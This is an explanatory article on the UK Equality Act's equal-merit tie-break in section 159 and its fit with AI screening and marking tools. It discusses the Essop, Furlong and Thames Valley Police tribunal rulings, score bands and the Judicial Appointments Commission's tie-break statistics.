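# The UK "equal merit" tie-break as a fairness rule for AI hiring and grading tools

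## Equal treatment, substantive equality and automated scoring

The equal-merit tie-break is a rule of British law, set out in section 159 of the Equality Act 2010. Since April 2011, it has let an employer choosing between two equally qualified candidates prefer the one whose group is under-represented or at a disadvantage. The rule assumes that a manager or panel reads the applications, meets the candidates and sometimes finds them equally good. Many employers now give part of that work to software that scores and ranks applicants, and exam bodies are studying software that marks students' answers. Whether a rule for human panels can constrain a scoring system depends on what it means to treat people equally and what it means for two people to be equally good.

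### Formal and substantive equality

Suppose an employer with one trainee post to fill gives every applicant the same numerical reasoning test. One applicant went to a college that coached its students for such tests, and scores 70. Another had never seen such a test before, and scores 64.

Formal equality means treating people by the same standard regardless of group. By that standard the employer has done nothing wrong, because both applicants sat the same paper under the same conditions and 70 is higher than 64. Substantive equality means taking account of groups' unequal starting points to achieve equality in practice. On this view an identical test is not enough, because part of the six-point gap may come from the coaching and have little to do with how well either person would do the job. If members of one ethnic group rarely get such coaching, the test will keep shutting them out of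 the post without anyone at the firm intending it. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *The Neutrality Fallacy*, a paper on machine learning and European Union (EU) discrimination law, that equal treatment alone will not produce equal outcomes where a group starts at a disadvantage for historical reasons.

Outsiders can check for formal equality, which also protects people from being judged as members of a group. Substantive equality requires someone to decide which differences count as unequal starting points and how much to allow for them. It may also disadvantage the coached applicant, who did nothing wrong.

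### Direct and indirect discrimination

British law draws on both ideas. It prohibits two main kinds of discrimination, both concerning protected characteristics, which are traits on which the law restricts different treatment. The nine protected characteristics are age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Social class is not one of them, so the uncoached applicant has a legal complaint only if the lack of coaching is linked to a listed trait.

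Direct discrimination is treating one person less favourably than another because of a protected characteristic. An employer who rejects an applicant for being Black discriminates directly, even without a hostile motive. The UK Supreme Court explained in *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017) that a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected characteristic counts as that characteristic. The court gave the example of an earlier case in which a council had relied on retirement age, which at the time differed for men and women.

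In an indirect discrimination claim under section 19 of the Act, the claimant must show that the employer applies a "provision, criterion or practice" to everyone, that it puts people who share the claimant's characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and that it puts the claimant at that disadvantage too. The employer then loses unless it shows that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

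*Essop* concerned a test much like the one in the example. The Home Office required staff to pass a generic Core Skills Assessment before they could be promoted to certain grades. In 2010 a firm of occupational psychologists found that Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, so if half of the white candidates had passed, about one in five Black and minority ethnic candidates would have. Candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. The likelihood of either gap arising by chance was 0.1%, but nobody knew what caused them.

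Forty-nine members of staff brought claims. The Home Office argued that they had to prove why their groups did worse on the test, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court disagreed, noting that none of the statutory definitions since 1975 had required an explanation. It held that claimants could establish the disadvantage from statistics. It sent the claims back to the employment tribunal, so the judgment does not settle whether the test was unlawful. The ruling still matters to anyone who runs a scoring system, because the reasons a model scores one group lower are often as unclear as the reasons for the gap at the Home Office.

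A disadvantage of this kind can be lawful. The Supreme Court gave the example of fitness standards for firefighters, for which an employer may have very good reasons, and it saw no shame in having to justify them. In a second appeal decided in the same judgment, a Muslim prison chaplain challenged a pay scale that rewarded length of service. The Prison Service had put Muslim chaplains on salaries only from 2002, so they had had less time to climb the scale. In 2011 their average basic pay was £31,847, against £33,811 for Christian chaplains. The court agreed that the scale disadvantaged Muslim chaplains but let stand the tribunal's finding that it was justified while the Prison Service moved to a shorter one.

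Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, explained that the ban on direct discrimination aims at equal treatment, while the ban on indirect discrimination assumes equal treatment and aims at a level playing field, which means equality of results wherever the employer cannot justify the barrier. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, make the same distinction in EU law, from which much of the British Act derives. Their example is a police force that rejects everyone shorter than 1.70 metres. The rule does not mention sex, so it is not direct discrimination, but it excludes most women, so the force has to justify it. Direct discrimination is allowed only under a short list of exceptions.

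Justification also limits how far the law promotes substantive equality. Weerts and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that differences in education between groups can justify a selection procedure that reproduces them, even when past discrimination helped to cause those differences. If the job requires numerical reasoning and the test measures it well, the employer can probably defend the test, so the uncoached applicant may still lose because of unequal preparation.

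### Positive action and positive discrimination

Positive action means lawful measures that reduce a group's disadvantage or under-representation. The UK government's guide for employers, *Positive action in the workplace* (2023), explains that it is voluntary. To use it, an employer must reasonably think that people who share a protected characteristic suffer a disadvantage connected to it, have different needs, or take part in an activity in disproportionately low numbers. The measure must also be proportionate, so the employer has to weigh the problem against the effect on everyone else. Any group, including men and white people, can qualify if the evidence supports it.

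Preferential treatment that fails these conditions is commonly called "positive discrimination", and in Great Britain it is generally unlawful direct discrimination, whatever the motive. The guide's examples include hiring someone solely because of a protected characteristic and setting quotas that apply regardless of merit. Targets are acceptable because they are not mandatory. Disability is an exception, since an employer may lawfully treat a disabled person more favourably than a non-disabled person without relying on positive action.

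If the employer filling the trainee post finds that some test questions reward familiarity with the format, have no bearing on the job and hold back one ethnic group, it can drop them as ordinary good practice, without special permission. Offering free preparation classes to an under-represented group before the test is general positive action, which section 158 of the Act covers. Giving the post to the uncoached applicant because of race, although the coached applicant is better qualified, is positive discrimination. The tie-break lies between these last two. The employer still assesses everyone by the same standard, as formal equality demands. It can take group membership into account, to allow for the unequal starting point, only when choosing between candidates of equal merit.

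### How a screening tool reaches a decision

A screening tool is software that scores, ranks or filters applicants before or during selection. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes a typical process in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The applicant submits a CV or answers a chatbot's questions. The software checks the application for certain words, skills or qualifications, then scores, ranks or filters it. High scorers may go forward to an interview with the hiring manager. An application that scores below a set threshold may be rejected before a recruiter sees it.

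The simplest tools count keywords. Others produce a learned score, a number that a trained model gives a person as an estimate of merit or future performance. The developer gathers records of earlier applicants or employees and an outcome the employer cares about, such as a manager's rating after a year in the job or whether the firm hired the person. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The model then uses a new applicant's details to produce a number, such as 0.71. Unequal preparation can affect this score. If test results are among the inputs, they include the coached applicant's extra six points. If the outcomes are past hiring decisions, the training data also reflects the preferences of the people who made them.

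The employer ranks applicants by score and selects those above a cut-off. The cut-off can be a fixed score or depend on the number of places. With 50 interview slots, it falls between the 50th and 51st applicants, however close their scores are.

Large graduate recruiters have an obvious reason to automate because they receive so many applications. *Large employers hire more apprentices as graduate jobs cut back* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that the 155 big companies in the Institute of Student Employers' 2025 poll hired over 31,000 students from more than 1.8 million applications, or roughly 58 applications per hire. According to the institute's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment*, 62% of employers expected to use AI in recruitment and 70% expected to increase automation in selection over the next five years.

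Uptake is patchier elsewhere. A 2025 employer survey by Ulster University found that only 4% had adopted AI in recruitment. *Resourcing and talent planning 2026* (2026), from the CIPD, the professional body for human resources, still describes the adoption of many recruitment technologies as "fairly limited", although 76% of the organisations that use such technology had increased their use over the previous year. These surveys used different questions and different groups of respondents, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

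The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* drew on evidence gathered from over 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions in which no person is meaningfully involved. The employers volunteered, so they may not be typical. If the finding holds more widely, there is often no panel at the early stages to notice or break a tie.

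### How automated marking produces a grade

Automated marking begins in much the same way. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual, describes several kinds of system. In the classical kind, designers choose features of an answer for the software to measure and train it on answers that human examiners have already marked. Newer systems use a large language model, a general-purpose model trained on vast quantities of text. Designers either train it further on marked answers or simply prompt it for a mark. A classical system always gives the same answer the same mark, whereas a large language model may give it different marks on different runs.

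Exam boards turn marks into grades in a separate step. They set the grade boundaries each year when marking is nearly complete, according to Ofqual's *Stakeholder Newsletter* (2026). The boundaries are lower if a paper was harder and higher if it was easier, so that each grade represents comparable work from year to year. A grade boundary is a kind of cut-off, but there is no quota for any grade. Unlike in hiring, one student's success does not take a place from another.

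In England these systems remain in a supporting role. Ofqual (2024) does not accept AI as the sole marker of students' work, partly because its rules require human judgement and partly because of the risk of bias, inaccuracy and opacity. The regulator kept this approach when it updated the policy in July 2026. Williamson sees more promise for now in using AI to check the quality of human marking.

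### Why equal merit decides the matter

The tie-break applies only when two candidates are equally qualified, so how often it applies depends on who judges this and how. Human panels have never had an exact method. Weerts and colleagues report that critics of the comparable EU requirement find it impractical to judge whether people with different backgrounds are similarly qualified, and think the requirement leaves room for arbitrariness and prejudice. Still, a panel can compare two quite different careers and conclude that neither candidate is better.

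A scoring system gives each candidate a number, often to several decimal places, so two candidates will seldom tie. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model that gives a woman 0.90 and a competing man 0.92, and ask whether hiring the woman would count as positive action. They expect judges to find this hard because the scores look precise but conceal their uncertainty. Williamson notes that the outputs of current AI systems vary, and that their confidence levels do not necessarily reflect their real accuracy. A gap of 0.02 could be a real difference between two people, or it could disappear if the vendor retrained the model.

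The same doubt applies to the scores of 70 and 64. If the test is too imprecise to distinguish between people six points apart, the two applicants may well be equally qualified, and the employer could consider the tie-break. If the test is precise and the skill matters, the coached applicant is better qualified, even if coaching is the reason, and preferring the other applicant because of race would be unlawful. Coaching may also have raised the score without improving the ability the job needs, in which case the score is a poor measure of merit.

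The tie-break's effect depends on how large a score difference the employer ignores. Suppose a tool scores applicants from 0 to 100, there are 50 interview places, and about ten applicants sit on each point of the scale around the cut-off. If only identical scores count as equal, the tie-break will rarely matter. If the employer ignores differences within one point on either side of the cut-off, the tie-break affects about 20 people. At five points on either side, it affects about 100, including all 50 who would have won a place on score alone, so the group preference could decide the entire shortlist.

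## What section 159 allows and how tribunals have applied it

Section 159 gives no figure for how large a difference in merit an employer may ignore. It permits the tie-break only under certain conditions, and a preference that fails any of them is direct discrimination. Employment tribunals interpreted these conditions in *Mr M Furlong v The Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019) and *Mr P Turner-Robson and others v The Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), and ruled against the police force in each case.

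### Who may benefit, and for what purpose

Earlier British law let employers train and encourage members of an under-represented group, but not prefer them when appointing. According to the official explanatory notes to *Equality Act 2010, Section 159* (2010), Parliament meant to allow as much flexibility as European law permitted where candidates are equally good.

The tie-break applies to promotion as well as recruitment, which *Equality Act 2010, Section 159* defines broadly. Recruitment includes deciding whether to offer someone a partnership, a place in barristers' chambers, a public office or "a service for finding employment", so the section may also cover recruitment agencies. It does not apply to certain judicial appointments or to Scottish public boards, which have their own rules. It also does not override other legislation, so an employer who meets all its conditions must still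 comply with data protection law, for instance.

As with other positive action, an employer using the tie-break must reasonably believe that the group it favours is at a disadvantage or under-represented in an activity. A group's different needs can justify general positive action but not the tie-break. The employer's belief must rest on some evidence, but not much. The UK government guidance suggests looking at the workforce's profile, asking comparable employers, consulting national labour surveys or talking to staff. An employer can favour more than one group if it has evidence for each.

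Under the guidance, participation can count as low compared with the local population, the people qualified to work in the sector or the rest of the workforce, and the choice of comparison can change the result. If women make up 15% of a firm's engineers, they are clearly under-represented compared with the local population, but perhaps not compared with the country's qualified engineers.

The preference must also be meant to enable or encourage people in the group to overcome the disadvantage or take part in the activity.

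### "As qualified as"

The preferred candidate must be "as qualified as" the rejected one. According to the explanatory notes, this is a judgement based on the criteria the employer uses to decide who is best for the job, which can include suitability, competence and professional performance as well as academic qualifications. Official guidance calls this "equal merit" and advises employers to fix their criteria first, then assess everyone against them.

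Merit in this sense depends on the post. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the public body that oversees the Act, gives the example of a retailer hiring a trainee fashion buyer. Only one applicant has a degree, and it is in French. The degree does not automatically make that applicant better qualified, because the retailer has to decide whether it is relevant to buying clothes. By the same reasoning, two people who are equally suited to one job may not be equally suited to another.

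Candidates do not need matching records. In an example from the 2023 government guidance, a health club is choosing a manager for a leisure facility. One applicant is a woman who has just finished a foundation degree in leisure management but has little practical experience. The other is a man who has no formal qualifications but has worked in leisure centres for several years. After interviewing both, the club decides they would do the job to the same standard. It may then prefer the man, because women hold all the other senior positions.

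According to the guidance, most employers are likely to use the tie-break at the end of the process, when they know everything relevant about the candidates, but they can also use it earlier. An older guide from the Government Equalities Office, which the tribunal quoted in *Furlong*, describes an accountancy firm that shortlists 20 candidates for its graduate scheme. When several candidates of equal merit compete for the 20th place, the firm gives it to one from an under-represented ethnic minority. This resembles what happens at a screening tool's cut-off, although the preference in the example decides only one place.

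Both guides warn against setting the standard too low. Suppose the pass mark is 70%, and one candidate scores 71% and another 91%. The older guide advised that it would "generally be wrong" to consider them of equal merit just because both had passed. The 2023 guidance uses the same numbers but gives a softer warning that treating the two as equal "may be vulnerable to legal challenge". The reasoning in both is that two people can be good enough for the job without being equally good.

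The older guide illustrated the point with a council that wants a more diverse workforce. The council sets a very low pass mark so that many people pass, then picks those with the protected characteristics it wants. Choosing one of them over someone who scored higher and was clearly better qualified would probably be unlawful.

A gap of 20 points is an easy case. Employers using a screening tool will mostly face much smaller gaps, such as 71% against 73%. Neither guide covers a gap this small, or the possibility that it comes from an imprecise test.

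### No policy, and a proportionate measure

An employer may not have a policy of favouring people with the protected characteristic in recruitment or promotion, even when candidates are equally qualified. The explanatory notes rule out automatically preferring them and require the employer to consider each case on its merits.

Under the government guidance, an employer may have a standing policy of being prepared to use the tie-break where appropriate, provided it keeps reviewing the need, but it may not routinely favour a group. In the guidance's example, a company goes into a selection exercise ready to use the tie-break to bring more women into its engineering division, but doesn't use it because one of the men is clearly the best candidate.

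That example is too clear-cut to show when readiness to use the tie-break becomes a routine. An employer might find a genuine tie in each of ten selection exercises and choose the woman every time. Each choice would meet the equal-merit requirement, but a tribunal could still suspect a policy of favouring women. A preference written into software is even more open to that suspicion, because the program will apply it to every tie it finds.

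The last condition is proportionality. The employer has to weigh the problem against the effect on other people and consider whether something else would work as well. The 2023 guidance says a good justification is unlikely if there are other options, and that employers may need to show that the preference is the only effective option. The EHRC's statutory code sets a milder test, which is whether the action is reasonably necessary or the employer could achieve the aim as effectively by means less likely to harm others. The code probably matters more in court, since tribunals take account of an employer's failure to follow it.

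Whether a preference is proportionate depends partly on the employer's size and how long the measure lasts. The guidance describes a voluntary organisation with five employees, all white, which would like a more diverse staff. The organisation decides that a preference would be disproportionate because it is so small and because ethnic minorities are represented in similar organisations. A measure that was proportionate at first can also become unlawful if the employer continues it indefinitely without checking whether the original problem still exists.

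### The Cheshire Police recruitment exercise

No court or tribunal in England and Wales had decided a case on section 159 before *Furlong*. The case concerned a large recruitment of police constables that Cheshire Constabulary ran from August 2017. In that year about 31% of the force's officers were women, and 1.32% were from ethnic minorities, compared with 3.09% of the county's population.

Candidates went through three stages. The force first checked their eligibility, including any convictions, and trained assessors marked a questionnaire about their competencies and motivation. Those who scored at least 9 went on to an assessment centre, where they took numerical and verbal reasoning tests, written and interactive exercises and a competency interview. The national pass mark at this stage was 50%, down from 60%. Finally, the force held its own structured interviews, which covered qualities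 such as decision making, professionalism and openness to change.

| Stage | All | Men | Women | Ethnic minority | LGBT | Disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 675 | 444 | 231 | 31 | 62 | 34 |
| Passed the questionnaire | 211 | 121 | 90 | 16 | 24 | 10 |
| Passed the assessment centre | 123 | 72 | 51 | 7 | 14 | 6 |
| Passed the force interview | 127 | 77 | 50 | 8 | 17 | 7 |

The last total is larger than the one above it because another 70 people had brought scores from earlier assessment centres and skipped part of the process. In all, 182 candidates attended the interview.

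Interviewers ticked boxes to record how well each candidate had shown the required qualities, and added comments. The force gave each candidate a pass or a fail instead of turning these records into scores, and "deemed" all 127 who passed to be equal. It did this deliberately, as the human resources manager had explained in an internal email that the assessment criteria would let the force apply positive action when choosing from a pool of candidates who had passed.

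The force told 85 of the 127 that it would consider them for the intakes of January to March 2018. It filled the places in this order:

1. candidates who were female, from an ethnic minority, LGBT or disabled;
2. candidates who spoke English as a second language, of whom there turned out to be none;
3. candidates who already worked for the force, for example as special constables or police staff;
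4. everyone else, by assessment-centre score.

Fifty of the 127 were women, so the first rule alone could account for more than half of the 85 places. Mr Furlong, a white heterosexual man without a disability, passed the interview, but the force put him on hold instead of giving him a place. Every candidate on its hold list was a white man without a recorded disability.

### Why the tribunal rejected the tie-break

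Furlong claimed direct discrimination on grounds of race, sex and sexual orientation, and the force relied on section 159. The force had to prove that it had met the section's conditions.

The force succeeded on the early conditions. Furlong's side argued that the relevant "activity" was appointment after the interview, while the force argued that it was service as a constable. The tribunal agreed with the force and found it reasonable to think that women, ethnic minorities and LGBT people were under-represented. The evidence was about these groups' numbers, so the tribunal was not persuaded that they suffered a disadvantage, but low participation was enough. Both sides accepted that greater diversity was a legitimate aim.

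The force failed all three remaining conditions. On equal merit, the tribunal found from the interview forms that the panels had often thought one candidate much better than another. Some interviewers had carried on scoring, and one successful candidate had 27 points out of 33. Another had "provided excellent answers". But interviewers called some other passes weak or borderline, and one candidate passed although the panel felt that she was not ready for the role. Another candidate had used a derogatory word for the people police deal with, and a manager did not want to support that candidate. The force recruited the candidate anyway and treated the word as a learning point.

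The assistant chief constable defended the method by arguing that a candidate either demonstrates a value or does not. This is the best argument for a pass/fail interview, because if the job requires certain values and the interview tests only whether candidates have them, everyone who passes is equal in that respect. The tribunal rejected the argument because the interviewers had plainly been judging how well candidates demonstrated the values.

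The fourth rule was also a problem, because once the force had placed the candidates it wanted to favour, it went back to ranking people by their assessment-centre scores. The force had deemed all 127 candidates equally good, but the tribunal reasoned that it could not have believed this if it then used merit to choose among those who were left.

To show where Furlong would have ranked, a paralegal on his side scored each box on the interview forms from 0 to 4. Furlong scored 76%, and by these calculations the force would have filled 56 of the 85 places before reaching him. The tribunal doubted that the method was completely reliable because it applied an old marking scheme to new forms. But it accepted that some form of scoring would have been possible, and concluded that Furlong would have got a job if the force had not applied positive action at this stage.

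That conclusion assumes that the forms could be compared across interviews. Different panels saw different candidates, and the tribunal could not establish how the force had moderated the panels' judgements. It also dismissed one inspector's praise to Furlong partly because the inspector could not know how candidates had done in other interviews. If some panels ticked boxes more generously than others, some of the differences between candidates were due to the interviewers, though the tribunal did not estimate how many. This does little to help the force's case, because it had candidates at both extremes, but it would matter in a closer case.

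On the second condition, the tribunal found that the preference amounted to a policy. The force had selected candidates on merit until the interview, but after that it had what the tribunal called a "blue print" for appointing people with the chosen characteristics first.

On proportionality, the tribunal considered what the force had already done to improve diversity. It had run open days, mentoring, targeted advertising and a two-day preparation course, and between 2015 and 2018 the share of officers from ethnic minorities rose from 0.61% to 1.46% and the share who were women from 29.24% to 32.78%. The tribunal thought that the force should have given those measures time to take effect, measured the results and perhaps tried the preference in a smaller exercise first. It also weighed the impact on 34 white men without disabilities, some of whom might have been stronger candidates than people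 who got places, and the risk that the public would lose confidence in new officers. It added that there was little sign that the interview was a particular barrier. Figures that the force disclosed late showed success rates at that stage of 100% for ethnic minority candidates, 73% for women and LGBT candidates and 89% for men.

The tribunal's view of the alternatives is debatable. At the rate of change in those three years, the force's share of ethnic minority officers would not have matched the county's 3.09% ethnic minority population until about 2024, and women would have taken far longer to reach half the force. An employer could reasonably find that slow. But an employer using the faster method still had to compare candidates, and the Cheshire scheme avoided doing so.

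### How narrow a band must be

An employer that has scores could avoid the worst of this by sorting candidates into bands, ranges of scores within which it ignores differences. The tribunal quoted 2014 guidance on this idea from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. A force that divides a large number of candidates into bands by percentage score must decide how narrow a band has to be for everyone in it to count as having equal merit.

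The College explains that a force may apply the tie-break between equally qualified candidates after an objective assessment that considers their personal circumstances. This test comes from rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. A force may not apply the tie-break to everyone who is sufficiently qualified, which would let a less qualified member of the disadvantaged group be chosen over a more qualified candidate from outside it. The College gives no numerical definition of equal merit, but finds "some flexibility" in its meaning. It cites Advocate General Saggio, an adviser to the EU court, who considered a requirement of absolute equality a fiction because two candidates are hardly ever on exactly the same footing.

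Candidates can be of equal merit under section 159 without identical scores, but passing the same assessment does not prove that they are equal. Most possible bands fall between these extremes. If Cheshire had ranked its 127 candidates by assessment-centre score and treated only those within a point or two of 85th place as equal, it would have used the tie-break for a handful of people it could barely distinguish on the evidence, and it could have explained why it chose that width. It would still have had to show that it had no policy of favouring people with the protected characteristic and that the measure was proportionate. Neither tribunal had to rule on such a scheme.

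*Furlong* makes it very hard to defend a band created by ignoring information that distinguishes the candidates. The force had such information and set it aside in order to create ties. An employer whose screening tool gives scores from 0 to 100 would do something similar if it reduced them to "suitable" and "unsuitable" and then preferred one group among the suitable candidates. An employer can lawfully ignore a difference between candidates only if it has a reason to think the difference does not reflect merit, such as the imprecision of the test.

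### Promotion without competition

In the Thames Valley case, the employer made no comparison at all. Thames Valley Police ran a programme to help officers from ethnic minorities reach senior ranks. *Independent Review into Thames Valley Police Employment Tribunal* (Wilson, 2025) reports that the programme started in 2021 with four officers, none of whom passed a promotion board in the first year. Participants found it hard to get the range of experience they needed, so the force began to consider "lateral moves", posting people on the programme directly to new roles at the same rank.

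In August 2022 a detective inspector's post in Aylesbury was about to become vacant. Three white British officers were interested and expected the force to advertise it. On about 8 September, a superintendent gave the post to an Asian sergeant on the programme without advertising it or holding a competition. The three officers claimed direct race discrimination.

The force argued that the posting was general positive action under section 158, which has no equal-merit condition, and did not rely on the tie-break. The sergeant had already passed the promotion board for inspector, so in the force's view the move was neither a recruitment nor a promotion.

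The tribunal disagreed because the force had earmarked a vacancy for recruitment and appointed someone to it. Section 159 therefore applied, whether the appointment was called a lateral move, a transfer or a promotion. This reasoning prevents employers from avoiding the equal-merit condition by relabelling an appointment as career development and using section 158 to prefer someone without comparing them to anyone else.

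The scope of the ruling is less certain. The tribunal also relied on the officer still being a sergeant when the superintendent made the decision, less than two weeks before the promotion to inspector was due to take effect. It thought the superintendent should have waited. Wilson, a former chief officer whom the local police and crime commissioner had asked to review the case, took this to mean that the same move might have been lawful later in the month. That is hard to reconcile with the tribunal's view that the label did not matter. The Act does not define promotion, and the tribunal knew of no earlier case that did.

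The decision depended on proportionality. The sergeant had recently missed out on another detective inspector's post but had done well enough that senior colleagues encouraged an application in Aylesbury. The sergeant had a very good chance of winning that post on merit, so the force did not need to give it to the sergeant outright. The tribunal found that the superintendent was concerned with making the programme work and had not weighed its effect on others. Nobody had carried out an equality impact assessment, a written check of how a decision affects different groups, even though a colleague had warned that the matter might go to a tribunal.

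The tribunal never had to consider whether the sergeant was as qualified as the three claimants. The force could not have answered that question, because it had not assessed them for the job. Wilson also found that the force had added lateral moves to its policy only after making the offer, and had kept no record of testing whether such moves were proportionate.

### The weight of the two rulings

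Employment tribunals are the lowest level at which judges decide such claims. Their rulings bind the parties but not other tribunals, which may follow the reasoning or depart from it. Only the Employment Appeal Tribunal or a higher court can give a binding interpretation of section 159, and none appears to have done so.

Thames Valley Police could have appealed. According to Wilson, its lawyers identified strong points of law that the tribunal might have misapplied. The chief constable considered these, the cost, the effect on the people involved and the wish to move on, and decided not to appeal. Before the hearing, the force had put its chances of winning at about even. Wilson also found very little case law on section 158 or section 159.

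Neither case was borderline, either. Cheshire treated 127 people as equal because they had passed, and Thames Valley compared nobody. A tribunal could therefore follow both rulings and still accept or reject a narrow band around a cut-off. The official guidance does not settle this either, and it is not law. Legal advisers have been cautious. Baker McKenzie's *Promotion of minority ethnic employee without any competitive process* describes the limits on positive action as "very strict" and notes that employers still have difficulty using the recruitment and promotion provisions.

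### Proposals for reform

Section 159 had not changed by late 2026. The official online text of the *Equality Act 2010*, up to date to 17 November 2026, lists pending amendments to several other sections but none to this one. The government guidance of April 2023 remains online and is now labelled as dating from the previous Conservative government.

The political argument has mostly been about other parts of the Act. On 9 June 2026 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to scrap the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how they promote equality. Local Government Lawyer's *Conservatives would scrap Public Sector Equality Duty, says Badenoch* (2026) reports that she wants to repeal it "in its entirety" because it exposes public bodies to legal challenge.

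That duty is in section 149, and the Institute for Government, a think tank, points out that it does not require positive action. Repealing the duty would therefore leave the tie-break available to both public and private employers, but it might make public employers less inclined to use the tie-break. The College of Policing's guidance, for example, presented positive action as one way for police forces to meet the duty.

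UnHerd's *The Equality Act's fatal paradox* (2026) reports that Reform UK has promised to go much further and repeal the whole Act, which the party believes causes unfair discrimination against white people. Repeal would remove both section 159 and the ban on direct discrimination to which it is an exception. Whether employers could then prefer one group more freely, or not at all, would depend on what replaced the Act.

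A House of Commons motion criticises the Act's positive action provisions, which include the tie-break, on the grounds that they contradict the Act's own measures against discrimination. Such a motion records the opinion of the members who sign it and does not change the law.

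## What tie-breaks have achieved in practice

The police forces in the two tribunal cases never found a genuine tie, so their cases are weak evidence of what a properly run tie-break achieves. The Judicial Appointments Commission (JAC), which selects most judges in England and Wales, provides better evidence. It has used a tie-break since July 2014 and publishes how often it does so.

The JAC's tie-break power comes from section 63 of the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, not from section 159 of the Equality Act. Section 63, set out in *Part 4 Judicial appointments and discipline* (2013), requires selection "solely on merit". In 2013 Parliament added that this does not stop the JAC from preferring one of two people "of equal merit" to increase diversity among judges. The addition lacks section 159's ban on a policy of favouring a group, so the JAC can have a standing policy and publish it.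 The JAC still requires each use of the tie-break to be proportionate.

### How the JAC breaks a tie

Before anyone applies, staff at the Judicial Appointments Commission (JAC) compare the sex and ethnicity of existing judges with population data, under its guidance *Equal merit*. If women or ethnic minorities are under-represented, either among all judges or at the level of the vacancy, the JAC publishes the evidence and tells candidates that it may use the preference. It considers only sex and race, and divides race into two categories, white and ethnic minority.

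The JAC then decides how many candidates it wants to shortlist, which fixes the cut-off. A tie matters only if the cut-off falls inside it. Suppose there are 200 places, 194 candidates score 80 or more on a test, and another 15 score exactly 79. The last six places must go to candidates from that group of 15, which the JAC calls a zone of equal merit. If exactly 200 candidates had scored 80 or more, there would be no tie to break, even if candidates shared scores elsewhere in the ranking.

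The Judicial Appointments Commission (JAC) defines equal merit differently for each type of assessment. In an online qualifying test, candidates are equal if they have the same overall score. After a paper sift or telephone assessment, they must have the same overall band and the same spread of grades across the skills assessed. This is a finer comparison than Cheshire Police made when it treated everyone who passed its interview as equal.

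The Judicial Appointments Commission (JAC) does not treat a candidate who scores 79 as equal to one who scores 80, even if a single lucky guess separates them. This strict rule makes the JAC unlikely to treat clearly different candidates as equal, but it probably fails to recognise some who are equally able.

Three commissioners, including at least one judge and one lay member, see the candidates' scores and the population data and decide whether to use the preference at shortlisting. If there are more tied candidates from under-represented groups than places, the commissioners may favour the least represented group.

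At the final stage, candidates with matching grades and bands are only potentially tied. A committee of commissioners considers each one individually, using all the evidence, before deciding whether they are equal. If the tied candidates are, for example, two white men, the preference cannot separate them, so the JAC gives them a second interview or an online test.

### How often the rule changes a result

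The original policy, the *Equal Merit Provision* (2014) of the Judicial Appointments Commission (JAC), covered only final decisions. The JAC used it for 14 of 308 recommendations (4.5%) in 2015–16, according to its *Judicial Selection and Recommendations for Appointment Statistics, April 2015 to March 2016* (2016). The *Judicial Diversity Update report* by JUSTICE, a law reform group, records a fall to three uses in 2017–18, all on the basis of gender, and none the following year. JUSTICE concluded that the rule had "failed to live up to its promise" and welcomed the JAC's 2019 decision to extend it to shortlisting, which JUSTICE had recommended two years earlier.

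Extending the rule to shortlisting made a large difference. The *JAC Annual Report 2019-2020* (2020) records 19 candidates who reached a shortlist through the rule in its first months at that stage. The Judicial Appointments Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2020-21* (2021) records 133, and its *Annual Report and Accounts 2021-22* (2022) records 183. Those 183 came from only four selection exercises, an average of about 46 each. The average was probably this high because many candidates took each online test and only a limited number of marks were possible, so large groups got the same mark. More than 7,500 candidates sat eight of these tests that year.

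The numbers have since fallen. The table adds figures from the Judicial Appointments Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2023-24* (2024), *Annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025* (2025) and *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026).

| Year | Advanced at shortlisting | Recommended for appointment |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | Rule not yet in use | 14 |
| 2017–18 | Rule not yet in use | 3 |
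| 2018–19 | Rule not yet in use | 0 |
| 2019–20 | 19 | 16 |
| 2020–21 | 133 | 7 |
| 2021–22 | 183 | 25 |
| 2022–23 | 184 | 25 |
| 2023–24 | 94 | 17 |
| 2024–25 | 32 | 6 |
| 2025–26 | 40 or 54 | 14 |

Two rows may be unreliable. The 2022–23 figures come second-hand from The Lawyer Mag's *UK's Judicial Appointments Commission to expand 'equal merits' approach for greater diversity*, and are suspiciously close to those for the year before. For 2025–26, the JAC's annual report gives 54 candidates at shortlisting, but the JAC's *Diversity Update* of July 2026 gives 40. Both give 14 recommendations, so the annual report's 54 may be the two stages added together by mistake (40 + 14).

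The tie-break rule affects a small share of the Judicial Appointments Commission's recommendations. In 2024–25 the Commission received 6,384 applications and made 944 recommendations, according to its summary of its *Annual report and accounts 2024-25*. Six of those recommendations (0.6%) depended on the rule. In 2025–26, 14 of 917 did (1.5%).

Even these counts probably overstate the effect, because some of the same people would have got through without the preference. In the example of 15 candidates tied for six places, suppose seven are women. A lottery would give women about three of the places on average. If the commissioners preferred women, women would fill all six places, but only about three of those would be due to the preference. The annual counts also don't show how many of the people shortlisted this way became judges.

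### The gap at shortlisting

The Judicial Appointments Commission (JAC) now uses the rule most at shortlisting, which is also where the ethnic minority share of candidates falls most. In 2024–25, ethnic minority candidates made up 27% of applicants for legal posts, 19% of those shortlisted and 17% of those recommended, according to the JAC's *Diversity Update* of January 2026. The JAC recommended 6% of ethnic minority applicants and 11% of white applicants. Black candidates made up 5% of applicants but 2% of those shortlisted, although those shortlisted did about as well as white candidates afterwards.

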